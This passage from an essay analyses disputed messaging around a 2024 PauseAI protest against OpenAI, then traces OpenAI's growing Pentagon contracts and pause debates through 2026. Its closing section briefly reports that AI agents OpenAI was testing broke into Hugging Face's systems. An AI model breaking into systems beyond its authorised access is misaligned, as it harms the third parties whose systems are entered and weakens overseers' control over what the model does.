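Elmore thought such an addition would be confusing. Her point was that OpenAI shouldn't cross certain lines at all, and conceding that this particular project might be good would have obscured that. The rewritten paragraph would probably persuade fewer people. Some would read "cybersecurity" and "suicide among veterans" and see no reason to protest. Those readers would have understood the demand and disagreed with it, but they couldn't discover their disagreement from the original wording.

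Elmore also said the nature of the work wasn't the crux for her, since she wanted OpenAI to refuse all military work. But it may well be decisive for readers who object to only some military work and are considering whether to support the protest.

Samin proposed, roughly, that organisers should want people to become more willing to attend as they learn more about the facts, and that something is wrong if they become less willing. As a strict test this is too demanding, because almost any cause loses a few supporters who look into it closely. It works well enough if it covers only the main facts. The nature of OpenAI's work for the Pentagon was clearly a main fact in a protest against that work.

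### The people Samin talked to

Samin had some evidence that people had misunderstood. The day after the protest, he talked to three participants who were surprised to hear what the work involved. Before the protest, one of his housemates had decided not to go after a short conversation about the details, finding the messaging misleading and not wanting to help spread it. The three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because of the announcement, and Samin thought they might have stayed home if they had known that OpenAI wasn't helping the Pentagon with weapons.

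This is at most eight people out of a crowd of dozens, and Samin chose whom to talk to and reported what they said. He also told the three participants and the housemate about the details, and he told at least the three participants that the policy change had made no difference to OpenAI's freedom to work with the military. That is his own theory, and OpenAI's statements count against it, so some of their surprise may have been at the theory. Later in 2024, in a comment posted as MikhailSamin, he wrote that the participants he had talked to felt the messaging was deceptive once they learned about the work, but they had learned about it from him, and he already thought the messaging was deceptive.

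The activists are better evidence in one respect, because they formed their opinions from the announcement before Samin could influence them. But he doesn't say he asked them what they thought OpenAI was doing. They could have known about the cybersecurity project and still opposed any help to the American military while its allies were at war in Gaza.

Samin's sample shows that some people misunderstood the announcement, but not how common the misunderstanding was. The paragraph's wording is stronger evidence, since anyone can read it and see what it leaves out. Elmore didn't dispute that people had misunderstood, and she told Jason that she was chagrined at having miscommunicated.

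The misunderstanding probably didn't change the turnout much, since the three participants would have joined a more general protest anyway. In the comment from later that year, Samin wrote that most people had come because of the risks of AI, not the Pentagon. Any damage was to people's understanding of OpenAI and their future trust in the organisers.

### What Elmore had heard before the protest

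Samin writes in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* that he warned Elmore on 31 January, twelve days before the protest. In a tweet, she had used the phrase about taking the Pentagon as a client, and he told her that he read it as "OpenAI is taking Pentagon as a client to help with offensives". He added that people who knew the background would be fine, but that others might get the wrong idea. He suggested she say instead that OpenAI described its work with DARPA as cybersecurity, that nobody knew whether it was also working on weapons, and that its governance structure wouldn't stop it from doing so. That version is still hard on OpenAI, so the warning can't have come from a wish to protect the company.

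According to Samin, Elmore replied by asking how she could anticipate misunderstandings like this one and what he would suggest. She also said she wouldn't say anything technically false. The announcement contained the same phrase about the Pentagon.

This is the most serious evidence against her. After the protest she wrote that she hadn't expected anyone to assume the work involved combat or weapons, and that she had perhaps suffered from the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining how something looks to people who know less than you. But Samin had told her exactly how it might look to them. Her remark about technical falsehood is also a little worrying, because avoiding false sentences is a low standard for publicity that even the disputed paragraph meets.

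There are several reasons not to conclude that she knowingly misled people. Samin began his warning by saying that his English might not be good enough and that he might be misreading her, which made the warning easy to dismiss. He mentions no second warning about the wording in his account, even though the two were in touch several times before the protest. He also seems to have forgotten the warning for a while, since he wrote in an edit to one of his comments that he had "later discovered" it. She could have forgotten it too while she was organising the protest.

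Elmore says she found his criticisms confusing. She thought he meant either that the work was acceptable because it was cybersecurity or that her publicity wasn't detailed enough, and she disagreed with both. The second is close to what he meant, so she had probably heard the objection and rejected it without seeing why it mattered, which is a failure of judgement rather than a plan to deceive.

Her behaviour in the discussion fits this. About an hour after Samin published his post, she asked Habryka whether he saw anything deceptive beyond her mistaken use of the word "charter". A little later she asked Samin whether he was really saying that people would assume a contract with the Pentagon had to do with weapons. Someone who had chosen the phrase for that effect could have pretended not to understand, but she had also mentioned in some of her other publicity that OpenAI still banned weapons,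 and a person trying to hide that fact wouldn't have done so.

They also disagree about whether she told him, weeks before the protest, that she had made her decisions and needed no more of his input. This matters little because, on either account, he had raised objections and she kept her wording. He offered to show their messages to a third party, but until someone independent reports on them, readers can judge the tone and emphasis of the January exchange only from the quotes he selected.

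### Misleading or deceptive

Jason distinguished between misleading people and deceiving them. Someone can mislead people, or leave them with a false impression, innocently or through carelessness. Deception normally requires intent, or as he put it, "deception requires a deceiver". He found the paragraph significantly misleading but declined to say whether it was deceptive, because he knew too little about Elmore's intentions. He asked Samin to use the milder word in his title.

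Samin at first answered that the effective altruism community as a whole had acted deceptively, because some of its members knew the truth and it still put out a message it expected to benefit from. On this view, a community can deceive people even if none of its members intends to, just as a company can mislead its customers when each department knows only part of the story. The view fits this case badly, because a few organisers put out the text and most members had no say in it. Another commenter objected that readers would take "deceptive" as a judgement of a person's character whatever Samin meant by it, and they evidently did. Elmore said she would have been placated if he had removed the suggestion of intent.

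He instead became more critical. He first said he wasn't accusing her personally, but after rereading the January messages he thought it more likely that she had known, and he changed the title and added her name. In a later comment, he wrote that PauseAI was "fine with using deception to achieve their goals". His published evidence doesn't support a claim that broad.

The corrected paragraph was misleading, although it contained no plain falsehood. It left out the fact that would have mattered most to someone deciding whether to support its demand, and its wording encouraged readers to assume something worse than the truth. The omission was easy to avoid, and a reader had pointed it out in time to fix it. The evidence about Elmore's intentions is weaker and points towards carelessness.

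She later said she would have changed a lot, including the language implying hypocrisy, and would have sent a fuller revision of the press release if somebody had handed her one. These regrets are mostly about the paragraph's last sentence, on boundaries and convenience. She didn't say she would have added the word "cybersecurity". If she had cut only the language about hypocrisy, readers would still have gone straight from "military and warfare" to the Pentagon as a client.

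### Who should check a campaign's publicity

Beyond an apology, Samin wanted the effective altruism community to design "mechanisms" to stop its members from putting out misleading messages, and he suggested stronger norms against acting alone. He thought misleading people was wrong even when the results were likely to be good, and he compared the reasoning behind it to the reasoning that led to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The principle is sound, but the comparison is far too severe for a missing clause in a protest announcement.

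The commenter JWS thought the affair was a "storm in a teacup" and asked whether Samin wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, to scan every press release. JWS argued that communities work through argument rather than by decree. Members debate what is acceptable, persuade one another or the onlookers, and behave differently next time. On this view, the argument under Samin's post was already the mechanism he was asking for.

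Samin replied that smaller organisations could do the checking rather than a central censor, or campaigners could ask outsiders with a different background to check the final version of a text and any late edits. Checking late edits is a useful suggestion because Elmore corrected the paragraph in a hurry, when a fresh reader would have helped most.

Elmore wrote the day after the protest that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation, didn't seek the movement's approval and wouldn't submit to its checks. She has a good case for giving the movement no formal role. Her group was addressing the public, and many effective altruists disagreed with its strategy or had ties to the AI companies it was protesting against. If such people had the power to delay a press release, they could use it to obstruct a protest they disliked for other reasons.

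A formal check also seems unlikely to have helped. Elmore had proofreaders, but she said they were as immersed in the subject as she was, and reviewers from the same movement would often have had the same blind spot. Samin did notice the problem, but his warning made no difference. A warning from another insider might not have either, unless the movement could have overruled her, which she would never have accepted. Informal advice had worked elsewhere. Samin says the leaders of the international PauseAI group toned down some alarming claims about cyberattacks on their website after he talked to them.

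Jason, who writes legal briefs and other specialised work for a living, gave more practical advice. His colleagues know too much about his cases to notice what a newcomer would misunderstand, so he recommended showing a draft to people from different parts of the intended audience and asking what they think it means. He also suggested that writers ask themselves whether an opponent could reply with one true sentence that would make reasonable readers feel misled. In his experience, a judge who has felt misled two or three times starts to distrust everything from that lawyer. He warned campaigners against publicity that a reasonable reader could find misleading, because readers who decide that both sides are misleading them will usually do nothing, which generally suits the stronger side.

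Jason admitted that lawyers on the same team often disagree about how much to say about facts that hurt their case. The announcement isn't a close call by his test, because OpenAI had already provided wording it could have used. In January, the company told The Washington Times that it didn't allow anyone to use its tools to harm people or develop weapons, and that it was working with DARPA on securing open-source software.

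Elmore's remedy was to have her first employee review all of the group's communications, so that someone who knew its work very well could catch errors like "charter". That would probably have caught the wrong word, but showing the paragraph to a stranger and asking what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon would have been a better way to catch the missing word.

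## What became of the two demands

OpenAI kept its military clients and took on more. In February 2024, it could describe its work for the Pentagon as cybersecurity and early talks about veterans. By the end of that year, it had agreed to help a weapons maker defend troops against drones, and in February 2026 it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### From drones to "warfighting"

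On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's drone data to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called this OpenAI's "most significant push yet into the defense sector".

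The partnership is hard to reconcile with a ban on developing or using weapons. Detecting a drone harms nobody, but "respond" presumably includes shooting it down. Suchman had warned about this kind of help in January 2024. OpenAI could answer that a drone has nobody on board and that the soldiers underneath it are the ones in danger. The press release in ASDNews, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), slightly weakens that answer because it lists "legacy manned platforms", meaning older aircraft with crews, among the threats, although the stated focus was on unmanned ones. Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supported the partnership in a Washington Post op-ed, *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024).

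OpenAI then won a contract with the Pentagon itself, worth up to $200 million, which it announced on 16 June 2025 in *Introducing OpenAI for Government* (OpenAI, 2025). The examples it gave were uncontroversial: better health care for service members and their families, simpler handling of purchasing data, and cyber defence. OpenAI didn't mention warfighting, but the Pentagon described the same award as covering "both warfighting and enterprise domains", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025). Sixteen months earlier, the protest's organisers had made the opposite omission, telling people about the military client but not the harmless work.

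The ceiling also made the contract look bigger than its initial commitment, which GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* put at $1.9 million. In July the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to leading AI developers, and Anthropic, Google and xAI got contracts with the same ceiling as OpenAI's.

Much more about these contracts became public in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of documents that the site had sued to obtain. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They would also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, receive briefings on its missions and plans, and join its staff in simulated crises. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher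 who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department. The government had blacked out much of the text, so the documents reveal more about how closely the two sides cooperate than about what they have built.

### The agreement for classified networks

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move these tools onto its classified networks. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, refused to sign unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement quoted by Local News Matters (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* says the government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries. A federal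 judge overturned the designation in August.

On 27 February, OpenAI reached its own agreement, which Altman called "definitely rushed". The next day, OpenAI published three "red lines" for its work with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Under these, the military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

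The contract wording that OpenAI published is weaker than this list. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The ban on using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause forbids what other rules already forbid, and the department writes some of those rules. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that the existing laws have wide loopholes and that the department could change many of the rules at any time. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text shows this only in part. It gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but none for "Department policy".

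OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. They run only in data centres, behind safeguards that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That is a decent argument that its models won't run on board a drone that chooses its own targets. But the arrangement doesn't stop a model in a data centre from ranking targets for an officer who then approves the strike.

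Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and he soon apologised for the tone and said the memo no longer reflected his considered views. But outsiders can do little to disprove his claim. The Intercept (2026) summed up OpenAI's assurances in March as "Just don't expect any proof", and the government blacked out the whole section on oversight before releasing the February contract.

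The readable parts of that contract allow OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the military commands that direct operations. OpenAI presents these embedded staff as a safeguard, and they may well notice abuses that staff in San Francisco would miss. But they are also there to make the system useful to the people they are watching, and these two roles can conflict.

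Another released document describes models for the Pentagon with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording, which the Pentagon had proposed in a draft. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in no active contract. Neither gave The Intercept the final text. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed.

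OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March that prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a new agreement. These changes addressed much of the public criticism, but they all concerned surveillance, and the published clause on autonomous weapons did not change.

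The Pentagon has since widened its choice of suppliers, signing agreements in May for classified networks with OpenAI and several other firms. DW counted seven companies, while *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists Oracle as an eighth. At the end of August, the Pentagon also approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

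OpenAI's agreement appears to still be in force. On 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* listed the same three restrictions as current. That month OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, to advise it and its partners on national security, according to Rai's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*.

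### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

The usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). OpenAI's October 2025 policy has the same line. Someone who read only that line would think OpenAI had become stricter since the protest.

But OpenAI also prohibits national security uses "without our review and approval", and it may grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions". Nearly three years after OpenAI removed the military from its list of prohibited uses, national security is on the list again, though customers can now seek permission. Samin claimed in 2024 that OpenAI could always sign a separate agreement with the Pentagon, and the policy now explicitly allows much the same arrangement.

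OpenAI decides what to approve under a set of principles that it published on 8 July with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The principles also cover its existing work for the Pentagon. Under them, targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", though they need heightened scrutiny. OpenAI's spokesperson had avoided the question of whether an army could use its models to help find targets in January 2024, but the company's answer is now a qualified yes. The principles don't rule out offensive operations either, because OpenAI thinks that the same capability can serve attack or defence.

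OpenAI still refuses to support systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization". A person does not have to approve each action, but people must decide beforehand what type of target the system may engage, where and for how long. A commander could apparently meet this standard by setting those limits and letting the machine choose targets within them. OpenAI calls the principles consistent with its promise that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but someone who read only the promise would probably have expected a stricter rule.

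In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) defended the general approach, saying that the use of AI in conflict was "increasingly unavoidable" and that the real question was how to limit the harm. It also wrote that it would work with the department to "remediate" any violation it found. In February it had said that it could end the contract. It may still be able to, but it is unlikely to do so over a first violation, since it expects to fix violations together with the department.

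### Testing the foot-in-the-door argument

Elmore and Max had feared that harmless military work would lead to something worse, and their prediction held up well. Within ten months OpenAI had partnered with a weapons maker, and within two and a half years its principles left room for targeting. The public ban on weapons survived, as OpenAI had said it would, but approved partners can now get exceptions to OpenAI's rules.

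Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*, reported that the leading developers had generally started, deepened or pursued military relationships that year, some by loosening their own policies. In 2025 Google reversed its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon gave xAI the same kind of contract as OpenAI, although Bloomberg had not named xAI among the companies helping with DARPA's competition. The forecast had attributed such changes to OpenAI's two small projects, but the Pentagon's eagerness to buy and a fear of falling behind China probably explain more of them.

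Anthropic's history complicates the argument. The company had helped with the same DARPA competition and taken the same kind of contract in 2025, but it refused the next step even at the risk of losing its government business, so early military work evidently doesn't commit a company to everything that follows. Still, Anthropic's military involvement was already extensive by then. The Intercept, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that American commanders used its model to identify targets in Iran.

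The evidence for the argument is better between 2025 and 2026. The prototypes became the basis for the tools on the classified networks, and OpenAI's February agreement amended its existing contract. When Anthropic dropped out, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, which knew Pentagon officials and had spent months adapting its models. This is roughly the process Elmore feared, but it began with a contract for warfighting prototypes. Nobody has shown a similar connection between the DARPA work and that contract.

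Max had worried about what OpenAI would learn if nobody objected. A few dozen people did object, outside its office, and OpenAI carried on. Perhaps the protest was too small to count as resistance, or perhaps OpenAI's decisions never depended on how much resistance it met. Either way, protesting early did not have the effect he hoped for.

The record also doesn't show that the 2024 work was harmful in itself. If DARPA's competition made hospitals' and power companies' software safer, that benefit doesn't depend on what OpenAI later sold to the Pentagon. Arguing that OpenAI should have refused even useful work because it made the later contracts more likely would require evidence of that causal link, which is missing. It would also require assuming that the later contracts are bad, which Probasco and many others would dispute.

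### The protest of 3 March 2026

On the evening of 3 March 2026, people again gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. This time the organisers were from QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. Platformer put the turnout at about three dozen.

The slogans at this protest are much better documented than those of 2024. Protesters chanted "1, 2, 3, 4, we don't want a robot war!" and "5, 6, 7, 8, no AI surveillance state!" They also chanted "Quit your job!" at the staff and chalked it on the street. Local News Matters reported signs reading "Sam Altman is watching you" and the words "No killer robots" on the pavement. As in 2024, the protesters met OpenAI's employees around the end of the working day. Employees who walked past avoided eye contact. OpenAI did not respond to Platformer's request for comment.

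The protest can't have caused the contract amendments, because OpenAI announced them the day before. Anger that built up over the weekend may have contributed, though OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. The amendments didn't satisfy Niki Dupuis, who attended the protest and told Local News Matters that nothing in the deal gave her confidence that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's. Platformer reported later that week that OpenAI was negotiating for further safeguards, but the company's public statement on the agreement shows no change after 2 March.

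In 2024 the organisers had to persuade people that cybersecurity work was a warning sign, but in 2026 protesters could object to an actual agreement for classified military systems, and OpenAI had published some of its wording. They mainly feared surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two issues over which Anthropic had refused to sign. There were still misunderstandings, as when Rick Girling, a retired teacher, pointed the reporter to a sign showing Altman and Hegseth with a humanoid robot and was astonished to learn that the picture was AI-generated.

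Customers did boycott OpenAI in 2026, though NewsBytes had been wrong to describe the 2024 protest as a call for a boycott. Reddit posts about leaving ChatGPT were getting tens of thousands of upvotes, but upvoting takes so little effort that the counts are weak evidence of how many people deleted their accounts. Many of the protesters said they had recently switched to another chatbot, and several had used Claude all along. Anthropic's refusal gave angry customers an obvious alternative. On 6 March opponents of the contract displayed model "killer robots" in front of the Capitol in Washington.

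The crowd was as mixed as in 2024. One woman had come to OpenAI's office worried about data centres' use of water and electricity, and others talked about billionaires or the Trump administration. David Krueger, a computer science professor, warned that AI "will kill everybody" and said he wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition", though the reporter doubted that one existed yet. None of the slogans in either report is a call for a pause, so Elmore's larger demand was even less visible here than in the headlines of February 2024.

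The turnout on 3 March was also similar, at three dozen people, although OpenAI's military work was by then much larger. A march on several AI companies' offices the week before had drawn up to 500 people, according to its organisers. More people may be willing to protest against AI in general than against a military contract, but three dozen is a respectable turnout for an impromptu protest.

### The demand for a pause

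No global pause on frontier AI exists, but OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

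None of this was the worldwide, government-enforced pause that Elmore wanted, because OpenAI chose when to stop and its competitors were free to continue. Since then, OpenAI has supported regulation of continued development. In October it told California's governor that it backed mandatory shutdown controls and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. The state's attorney general sued it in November over how it tests its models, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. Elmore was willing to settle for a slowdown, but audits would bring one only if companies had to pass them before continuing development.

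There is no evidence that the February 2024 protest contributed to any of this. The pauses followed security failures that, as far as the accounts show, no one at the protest had predicted. OpenAI has no response to the protest on record and doesn't mention it in its later statements on military work. The company says it developed its July 2026 principles with an outside expert, David Kris, and through listening sessions with its staff. Elmore had hoped to reach those employees on their way home, but nobody has reported that any of them raised the protest.
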